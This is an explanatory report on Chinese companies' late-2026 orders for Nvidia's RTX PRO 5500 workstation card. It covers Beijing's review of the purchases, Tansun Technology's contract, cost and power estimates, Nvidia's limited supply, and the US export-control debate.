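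Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, is practical on a limited scale. NVIDIA lists it among the uses of the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Training needs far more memory than inference because the system must also store the planned change to each parameter and a record of earlier changes. A common method uses 16 bytes per parameter, so even an eight-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB, or two cards. Engineers can reduce this by freezing the original parameters at 4 bits and training a small number of added ones. One card can then fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, though slowly.

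The cards are poorly suited to very large models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro or Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, though groups of 16 or more can hold them. Pipeline parallelism suits work that can wait overnight, but for live conversations a company would pay for many cards that sit idle much of the time, waiting for data from each other. It makes more sense to run these models on H200s, Huawei's accelerators or Alibaba's own supernodes, and to free up that hardware by moving other work to the workstation cards.

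The card is least suited to training a new frontier model. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, training a single copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take 25.6 terabytes, which would fill more than 300 cards, and a company would need thousands of cards to finish within a few months. The cards would have to exchange results continually over PCIe, which is less than a third as fast as the links between the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. A cluster that large could also count as a supercomputer and need a US license.

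## Late September and October 2026: Beijing's review and the orders for three million cards

A card that meets US export rules is of little use to a Chinese company if Beijing objects to it. Beijing had objected to the RTX 6000D a year earlier, so ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent needed to know whether it would also object to the RTX PRO 5500 before they could rely on the card.

### The ministry's questions

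The first sign of Beijing's review came on September 27, about two weeks after the card appeared on Nvidia's website. The Information, a US technology news site, cited two unnamed people who said China's technology ministry had asked some companies how many of the cards they planned to buy and what for. The ministry had also told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to a summary of the article, *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) identifies the ministry as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and says ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies it asked.

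Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance and the ministry had not commented publicly by that Sunday.

The companies had good reason to want a clear answer. Liu's *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* reports that in summer 2025 the internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases of Nvidia chips because of concerns about data security. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company that year, stockpiling them for fear that Washington would cut off the supply. Chinese regulators then restricted its use of Nvidia chips, even those it already owned, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. A canceled order delays a company's work, and a restriction on chips it has already bought also ties up its money in idle hardware.

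Beijing may not follow through on an intention to approve purchases, and even approved chips may not be allowed into mainland China. In January 2026 it reportedly approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s. The Next Web reported in August that when the first ones were shipped, ByteDance and Tencent were told to keep them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs service.

The ministry probably asked about uses because it also looks after China's chipmakers. Huawei's and Alibaba's own accelerators can replace Nvidia's most easily in inference, so a card bought for inference competes directly with them. But Chinese factories could not make enough accelerators to meet demand in 2026, so importing Nvidia cards took few sales from domestic chipmakers. That would explain why the ministry was more welcoming than the internet regulator had been.

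### The Reuters report

Reuters reported the orders on October 20, citing three people who asked not to be named because their employers had not authorized them to speak. Not all three confirmed every claim. The table, based on the Reuters report and Stan's summary, shows how many confirmed each one.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million cards, with a total list price above $35 billion | Two |
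| Each card costs about $11,400 | Two |
| All customers in China together ordered more than six million | Two |
| The companies want the cards mainly for inference | Three |
| Hope of buying stronger chips has faded, and computing power remains scarce | Two |
| Nvidia cannot guarantee that it will fill the orders | Three |
| Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for | One |
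| Nvidia can make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027 | One |

The three companies did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). The published figures do not show how many cards each company ordered.

Chinese companies ordered the RTX PRO 5500 untested, at least six weeks before Nvidia planned to send out any samples. On October 9, Nvidia's website still described the card as "coming soon". In 2025, by contrast, Chinese companies tried samples of the RTX 6000D, and many then decided against it.

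### Tansun Technology's contract

One much smaller order is documented. Tansun Technology, a Beijing company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, sells software and consulting mainly to banks and recently began renting out computing power. On the morning of October 9, it announced on WeChat that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s from an unnamed "Company X". Its shares closed 12% higher that day, according to Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

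The announcement gave no price, delivery dates or intended use. The Shenzhen exchange later told Tansun and its board secretary in a letter that the announcement was inaccurate and incomplete and gave too little warning of the risks, according to 金融界's *天阳科技及董秘收深交所监管函，GPU采购信披不准确不完整* (2026), a summary the site labels as AI-generated. Under pressure from the regulator, Tansun published a formal filing on October 13, *关于签订日常经营合同的公告* (2026).

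The filing warns that deliveries may be late, the cards may perform worse than expected, and fewer than 20,000 may arrive. It cites the chip supply chain, industry demand and foreign technology controls as causes. The filing came a week before Reuters reported similar doubts, and Tansun's board is legally responsible for it, so it is independent evidence that buyers already expected a shortage.

The contract puts most of the supply risk on Tansun. Tansun pays a deposit, then pays for each batch after inspecting it and before the seller ships it. The seller owes a penalty for late delivery unless it can show that the manufacturer caused the delay. If the manufacturer fails to supply the cards, the contract ends and the seller only has to return Tansun's money. Tansun can lose its deposit if it is more than 30 days late with a payment.

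Another clause requires Tansun to help provide copies of its contracts with the end users if the manufacturer conducts an audit and the end users agree. The filing does not give a reason for the clause, but Nvidia could use the contracts to show that the cards had not gone to a military buyer or a supercomputer, for which it would need an export license. The clause also suggests that Tansun expects other companies to use at least some of the cards.

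It is less clear who those companies are. The filing lists inference first among the uses, followed by graphics, engineering simulation and video, and says the customers are mainly in media, health care, education and research. That closely resembles Nvidia's description of the card as a tool for professionals. But Tansun describes its rental business as serving leading internet platforms and developers of general AI models, according to 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026). Some of the cards could therefore do the same kind of work that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have planned.

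If so, the total of six million cards may count some demand twice. A large internet company might order cards from Nvidia's partners while negotiating to rent capacity from a company like Tansun, which places its own order. Buyers who expect Nvidia to supply only part of each order also have a reason to ask for more than they need. How much this inflated the total is unknown. Tansun's order and the 5,000 cards that The News International reported Weimob was planning to buy make up only about 0.4% of the six million.

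Tansun may struggle to pay for the cards. It had about 508 million yuan in cash at the end of June, while the cards could cost more than two billion, according to 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应* (2026). Two billion yuan is more than Tansun's revenue in 2025, when it lost 138 million yuan. The company says it will combine its own money with bank credit and leasing, and that delivery in batches will let it reuse funds. Tansun has not disclosed the price, but 证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品 用于AI应用推理等* also cites an estimate of two billion yuan.

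### The cost and power of three million cards

Reuters' figures are consistent with each other. At $11,400 per card, the reported $35 billion would buy about 3.07 million cards, which fits "more than three million". At the same price, the six million cards ordered by all Chinese customers would cost $68.4 billion.

The price is harder to check. In November, TechRadar found the card listed in the United States for $17,999. At that price, the three companies' orders would be worth about $55 billion. However, large customers usually pay less than a reseller charges for a single card, and rising memory prices may have increased the price in this later listing.

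Chinese prices are closer to Reuters' figure of $11,400. 第一财经 found an online shop taking advance orders at 89,999 yuan in early October. At the exchange rate Yicai Global used that day, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, $11,400 is about 76,000 yuan, or about 86,000 with China's 13% value-added tax. Reuters' figure is therefore plausible as a price before tax.

Besides the cards, the buyers would have to pay for servers. At eight cards per server, three million cards would need 375,000 servers, each with its own processors, main memory, power supplies and network connections.

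Each card draws up to 600 watts, so three million could draw 1.8 gigawatts, nearly as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. If the other server parts add a quarter to that, and cooling and other building systems add a quarter to the new total, the figure rises to 2.8 gigawatts (1.8 × 1.25 × 1.25). Actual use would be lower because cards rarely run at full power all the time.

Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. A card running at 600 watts all year uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which at half a yuan each costs roughly $400, or between 3% and 4% of the card's price. Finding sites with enough power for all the cards would be harder than paying for the electricity.

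### The companies' options

The companies could have bought or rented other hardware, or waited for something better. The next table compares the cost of memory and memory bandwidth in the Nvidia products with available prices. It covers only the cards or accelerators, without servers. The H200 price is the $35,000 that Jiang and colleagues used, and the higher figure assumes Nvidia passes on the entire 25% US tariff.

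| Product and price | Price | Per GB of memory | Per GB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500, reported order price | $11,400 | $136 | $8.20 |
| RTX PRO 5500, US listing | $17,999 | $214 | $12.90 |
| RTX 6000D, 2025 | $7,000 | $83 | $5.00 |
| RTX PRO 5000 (72 GB), Chinese online shops | $9,100 to $11,500 | $127 to $160 | $6.80 to $8.60 |
| H200, before tariff | $35,000 | $248 | $7.30 |
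| H200, with tariff | $43,750 | $310 | $9.10 |

At the reported order price, the RTX PRO 5500 costs about half as much as the H200 per gigabyte of memory and about the same per unit of bandwidth. That makes the card attractive for holding a model that takes up a lot of memory but reads only a small part of its parameters for each token.

About 900,000 H200s would match the combined memory bandwidth of all the cards the three companies ordered, and would cost about $31 billion before the tariff. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw about 0.6 gigawatts, a third as much as the workstation cards, and they would fit in far fewer servers. The purchase price alone therefore does not explain why the companies ordered so many RTX PRO 5500s.

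Buyers can be more certain of getting permission for the RTX PRO 5500 than for the H200. Each H200 sale needs a US license and then Beijing's consent. The RTX PRO 5500 probably needs no US license if Nvidia has capped its computing power as expected, and the Chinese ministry had signaled its consent. The US government could still restrict the card by letter, as it did the H20, before Nvidia begins commercial deliveries in 2027.

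| Option in October 2026 | US rules | Beijing's position | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | Probably no license | Reported intention to approve | Runs CUDA programs |
| H200 | License for each sale | First shipments reportedly held in Hong Kong | Runs CUDA programs |
| Chinese accelerators | No US export of the chip | Preferred | Developers must adapt code written for CUDA |
| Nvidia accelerators in data centers abroad | Renting allowed, but at risk of new limits | Limits on sending personal data abroad | Runs CUDA programs |
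| Waiting for stronger Nvidia chips | Depends on future decisions | Unknown | Would probably run CUDA programs |

Chinese accelerators carried the least political risk in China, but there were not enough of them. Their prices are hard to compare because Huawei sells mainly to large customers and does not publish a price list. The Ascend 910C reads its memory at about 3,200 GB/s, so at any price below about $26,000 it would cost less per unit of bandwidth than the RTX PRO 5500, not counting the cost of adapting software. The companies could also use both, keeping programs that depend on CUDA on Nvidia cards and moving others to Chinese hardware.

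Renting abroad let the companies use accelerators they could not import, such as the B300. It was less suited to answering users in China, and it depended on rules that were about to tighten. If the 51% quota for non-Chinese customers that Downing reported in November applies to computing capacity, a provider with 10,000 accelerators could rent at most 4,900 to Chinese companies, and only if other customers rented the rest. The companies did not know of the quota in October, but earlier changes to US rules had given them reason to expect new limits.

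Waiting was reasonable in 2025, when it seemed the companies might be able to buy the H20 and the B30A. A year later they had less to wait for, and every month without enough hardware limited what their apps and cloud businesses could offer. A company could also place an order to hold its place in the queue until 2027 while it watched for better chips. The cost of cancelling would depend on its contract. Tansun's contract includes penalties for backing out, but the terms agreed by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are not public.

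Nvidia already sold a similar card, the 72 GB RTX PRO 5000, which costs about the same per unit of memory and bandwidth as the RTX PRO 5500 but draws half the power. The reports on the orders do not explain why the companies chose the RTX PRO 5500. It has 17% more memory, so each card can hold a somewhat larger model or serve more users. The companies may also have bought as many RTX PRO 5000s as they could find, since Chinese technology companies had already acquired more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs.

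Reuters' sources said that the companies needed the cards for inference, that computing power was scarce, and that hope of buying something stronger had faded. Reuters attributed the rush to US restrictions and the card's compliance with export rules. CUDA, the low price per gigabyte and the ministry's signal may also have influenced the companies, but these reasons are inferred rather than reported. CUDA probably did, because the companies already run so much software on Nvidia hardware.

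The three companies may have ordered extra cards because they feared new restrictions or small allocations, though this explanation is more speculative. ByteDance, at least, had done something similar when it stockpiled in 2025.

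## November and December 2026: how few cards will arrive, and the argument over the rules

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, but Nvidia will probably deliver only tens of thousands to all its Chinese customers by early March 2027 and several hundred thousand by the end of that year. For now, Nvidia's production limits the supply of this card more than US rules do. The shortage has given both sides of the export-control debate new arguments.

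### The delivery estimates

In October, Reuters' sources had estimated that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of its partners' orders and could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027. Early samples were due in December, and commercial deliveries were to start in the first quarter of 2027.

Bloomberg published more detailed figures on November 4, also from unnamed sources. The sources expected Chinese customers to get "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards they ordered over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) gives the period as four months, with several thousand cards arriving by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February. Bloomberg's sources expected Nvidia to raise production after that and ship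 about 700,000 by the end of 2027, but said this total could change.

The next table converts each estimate into cards, using the six million that all customers in China had ordered.

| Estimate | Buyers | Period | Share of six million | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to partners (Reuters) | Nvidia's partners | Not given | 5% to 10% | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Production ceiling (Reuters) | Everyone, worldwide | 2027 | At most 50% | Up to 3,000,000 |
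| Early deliveries (Bloomberg) | Chinese customers | Four months to early March 2027 | About 1% | About 60,000 |
| Later total (Bloomberg) | Chinese customers | To the end of 2027 | About 12% | 700,000 |

The 1% figure covers only the first few months, so it is not a sharp cut from the 5% to 10% that Reuters reported two weeks earlier. Bloomberg's total for the longer period is slightly higher than Reuters' range, but it depends on a steep increase in production. If Nvidia delivers 60,000 cards by early March, it will have to deliver about 64,000 a month for the rest of 2027 to reach 700,000.

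The three million figure is the least useful of these for Chinese buyers. It is a worldwide maximum from a single source. Buyers outside China can get the faster RTX PRO 6000, so they have little reason to take the other 2.3 million cards, and Nvidia will probably make far fewer.

If Nvidia divided the cards in proportion to orders, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together would get about 30,000 by early March and 350,000 by the end of 2027. Tansun Technology, which ordered 20,000, would have 200 in March, enough for 25 servers. Nvidia may instead favor its largest customers. Smaller companies are still trying to buy the cards, though. The News International reported Weimob's purchase plan on November 26, three weeks after Bloomberg's report.

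Bloomberg valued the orders at about $70 billion. The total had probably changed little in two weeks, since the orders of all Chinese customers already came to about $68 billion in October. Tom's Hardware treated the $70 billion as an increase from $35 billion, but the earlier figure covered only the three large companies.

Even 700,000 cards would add only modestly to China's computing power. Their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of about 306,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, roughly half the number Huawei planned to make in 2026. At the speed Trifonova measured for RTX PRO 6000s running a small model, 60,000 cards would process 1.5 trillion tokens a day and 700,000 would process 17 trillion. ByteDance's Doubao models alone processed 180 trillion a day in June. A real service would process more than this estimate because it can reuse the KV caches of earlier requests.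 The first deliveries would still make little difference to companies this large.

### Why Nvidia cannot easily make more

According to Stan, two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for Rubin, its next platform for large data centers, starting in 2027. TSMC declined to comment.

Rubin's processors use a newer manufacturing process than GB202, the chip in the RTX PRO 5500, so they do not compete with it for exactly the same production lines. But TSMC can convert older lines to the newer process, because the two processes share most of their equipment. Nvidia's current data-center accelerators compete more directly with GB202 for production, since TSMC makes them with versions of the same process.

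Nvidia has a strong financial reason to favor accelerators. TSMC makes chips on 300-millimetre silicon wafers, each with room for about 70 GB202 chips or 63 H200 processors. If every chip worked, a wafer of GB202s would yield about $800,000 worth of RTX PRO 5500s at the reported order price, while a wafer of H200s would bring in about $2.2 million at $35,000 each. Some of that difference pays for the H200's HBM and complex packaging. But Nvidia also has US customers for its best chips, and Europa Press reports that the company gives priority to the advanced, high-margin products that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use.

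Memory is another likely bottleneck. Each card uses 28 GDDR7 modules, so three million cards would need 84 million. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both GDDR7 and HBM. HBM has become very profitable, and using more wafers for it leaves fewer for GDDR7. Still, Reuters' sources blamed TSMC capacity, so it is unclear how much the memory shortage limits this card.

Nvidia also has to share GB202 chips among several products. The RTX 5090 gaming card needs as many working blocks as the RTX PRO 5500, so a chip good enough for one is good enough for the other. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. TechRadar calculates that the RTX PRO 5500, with the same chip configuration, brings in about 5.7 times as much at the reported Chinese order price, and that its extra memory explains only a small part of the difference.

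On October 10 a leaker known as MEGAsizeGPU wrote that all future GB202 chips would go to professional cards. Another leaker shared a supposed factory notice ending production of every version of the RTX 5090. Six days later Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, said in Taipei that the company had definitely not discontinued the card, but acknowledged that supply was tight.

TechRadar points out that Fisher's denial does not rule out a shift of chips from gaming to professional cards. In late October the German overclocker der8auer reported that one manufacturer of RTX 5090s could no longer order the GB202 chips and memory it needed. In earlier shortages it had joined a waiting list, but this time it could not. The manufacturer was unnamed, but its experience is more consistent with Nvidia's financial incentive to favor professional cards than with an ordinary shortage. Taking chips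 from the RTX 5090 would let Nvidia make more RTX PRO 5500s without new capacity at TSMC, though each would need 2.6 times as much memory as an RTX 5090.

### Whether six million orders reflect real demand

Rationing encourages buyers to order more than they need, and the effect can grow quickly. Suppose two companies each need 100 cards, and Nvidia has only 100 to divide in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 300, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. The second company then raises its order to 300, and each gets 50 again.

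The two companies' orders have grown from 200 to 600, but neither company has gained anything. Nvidia now fills 17% of orders instead of 50%, although supply and real need haven't changed. The same thing could have happened with the RTX PRO 5500, so the number of cards is a better guide to the shortage than the percentage of orders filled.

Buyers can also order the same cards through several of Nvidia's partners and cancel the other orders once one partner delivers. The network equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001, after customers who had ordered too much during a shortage stopped buying. Nvidia therefore has good reason not to reserve factory capacity for six million cards just because customers asked for them. Kwon also doubts that the full value of the orders will turn into sales.

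None of the reports say that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent inflated their orders. If their contracts include large deposits or cancellation penalties, those would discourage over-ordering. Nvidia could also reduce the incentive to over-order by basing each company's allocation on its past purchases or on the servers it has ready.

The six million figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on how many cards Chinese customers wanted at about $11,400 each. Still, the shortage is almost certainly real. The 700,000 cards that Bloomberg's sources expected by the end of 2027 would be enough only if buyers needed less than an eighth of what they ordered. Even if they ordered twice what they needed, they would still want more than four times that many cards.

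### Higher prices

A US reseller listed the RTX PRO 5500 for $17,999 in November, 58% more than the price reported for the Chinese orders. That was also more than the $16,000 Nvidia was charging in August for the stronger RTX PRO 6000. The reseller may have set a high price because it did not yet have the card, and a single listing is not enough to establish what the card will usually cost.

The RTX 5090 has also become much more expensive. TechRadar has reported prices of up to $9,000, though not specifically in China, where unofficial traders sold it for less than about $3,500 in September 2025. Even at $9,000, the gaming card would cost about $5 per GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with $8.20 for an RTX PRO 5500 at the order price. But its memory would cost $281 per gigabyte, about twice as much as the RTX PRO 5500's, so it would be a poor substitute for models that need a lot of memory.

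Smuggled accelerators have followed the same trend. According to Downing, the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million by November, and Chinese companies are running short of both the Nvidia hardware they rent abroad and compliant cards at home.

### Nvidia's case against the rules

Nvidia did not comment on the delivery figures. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that outdated US export controls and China's own limits on American imports were holding back American companies. The spokesperson said the US controls cover gaming products that are almost five years old. Europa Press published the statement in Spanish.

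The spokesperson was probably thinking of the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 whose total processing performance (TPP) is above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's best argument is that this limit has barely changed since 2022, while chips have become many times faster. The B300's TPP is more than ten times the limit. If the limit stays fixed, it will cover more and more ordinary products, a problem the Bureau of Industry and Security itself worried about in 2023.

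A supporter of the limit could reply that an old chip stays just as useful after a better one comes out. The RTX 4090 is as fast as it was in 2022, and engineers have since learned to run AI models on it more efficiently. If Washington raised the threshold every time Nvidia introduced a faster chip, China's computing power could keep pace with America's.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and blames them for Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market. On this view, the rules push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and write software for its hardware. Huawei then has more money to improve its chips, and the United States loses sales and influence over the software that developers use. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department defended the H200 sales on similar grounds.

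The RTX PRO 5500 orders only partly support Huang's argument. They show that Nvidia could sell far more in China if it had permission and enough chips. But they suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia hardware and CUDA after four years of restrictions, even when the available card is weak. Beijing was promoting domestic chips anyway, and Huawei had enough customers but too little factory capacity.

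Looser rules would not end the shortage quickly either. Nvidia cannot fill the orders for a card that Chinese companies are already allowed to buy, so if it could also sell them the B300, it would at first mostly be diverting accelerators from customers elsewhere. Nvidia could reasonably answer that it would have reserved more factory capacity years ago if it had been able to count on China, but that argument applies only to future supply.

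### Two opposite cases for the rules

Some supporters of export controls have long wanted the rules to cover chips like this. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to fit just below a limit and it still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". The RTX PRO 5500 looks like that kind of design, because its memory bandwidth is just below the reported limit.

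John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, objected to sales of the H20 in July 2025 because it was so good at inference. The same concern applies to the RTX PRO 5500 if China can buy enough of them. Three million cards would have the same total memory bandwidth as about 900,000 H200s, more than twice the number that Beijing reportedly approved in January. If Nvidia has kept the card below the TPP limit, none of the conditions attached to H200 licenses would apply.

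However, the combined bandwidth makes the cards seem more dangerous than they are, because they are far less useful than H200s for training and for very large models. New limits would also affect the studios and engineering firms for which Nvidia says it made the card. Lowering the memory bandwidth limit to 1,300 GB/s would also restrict the RTX PRO 5000. A license requirement for large sales to cloud companies would be more precise, but buyers could try to avoid it by splitting their orders among many small firms.

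In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed a different kind of limit. China could buy only chips slightly better than those it could make in large numbers, and its total AI computing power would be held to a tenth of America's. The RTX PRO 5500 would easily pass the first test, since Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than twice the card's bandwidth and computing power, but millions of the cards might still push China over the limit on total computing power. A weakness of the current rules for workstation cards is that they apply to each product separately and do not limit how many a company can buy.

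The orders also support the opposite view, that the controls are working. Some of the world's richest technology companies are waiting for a card with about 30% of the H200's memory bandwidth. They would be unlikely to do this if they could freely import better accelerators. They also want the card mostly for inference, while the US rules were aimed mainly at the large systems that train advanced models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. Bloomberg's report concluded that the shortage would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to match the newest American models, according to Europa Press.

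But Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close to the frontier. On November 4, the day of Bloomberg's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's tests, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at coding and came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Europa Press attributes this to software improvements that let Chinese developers manage with fewer and weaker chips.

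A company needs far more computing power to serve hundreds of millions of users than to demonstrate a model in tests, so a good model does not prove that the controls have failed. The RTX PRO 5500 orders suggest that the controls are limiting how much AI Chinese companies can offer, and at what cost. The orders are weaker evidence of a limit on how good Chinese models can become, because companies have also trained models on rented accelerators abroad.

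### Official steps up to early December

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have announced a measure aimed specifically at the RTX PRO 5500 by early December. Both governments were focused on other routes to Nvidia's hardware.

In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop certain foreign users from accessing advanced computing power based on American technology. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned customers they could be sued under the rule for serving Chinese clients, and that a related bill was pending in the Senate. The rule may have increased demand for the workstation card, because hardware that companies such as Tencent can install in China becomes more valuable to them when they can rent less capacity abroad.

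On November 18, Ferreira (2026) reported in *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental* that Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new limits on renting and exporting Blackwell hardware. The RTX PRO 5500 is a Blackwell product, but there is no sign that the new restrictions cover it. When Weimob announced its purchase plan eight days later, The News International still described the card as compliant with US export rules. China's technology ministry had not publicly confirmed its reported intention to approve purchases.

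Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, accused Nvidia and the Trump administration of "trying to do something illegal" by arranging for the government to collect fees on AI accelerators sold to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Meeks also questioned Nvidia's donation to President Trump's White House ballroom project, according to Shilov (2026), in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. The dispute concerns accelerators such as the H200, which Nvidia needs licenses to sell to China. If the RTX PRO 5500 needs no license, Nvidia can sell it there without such a fee.
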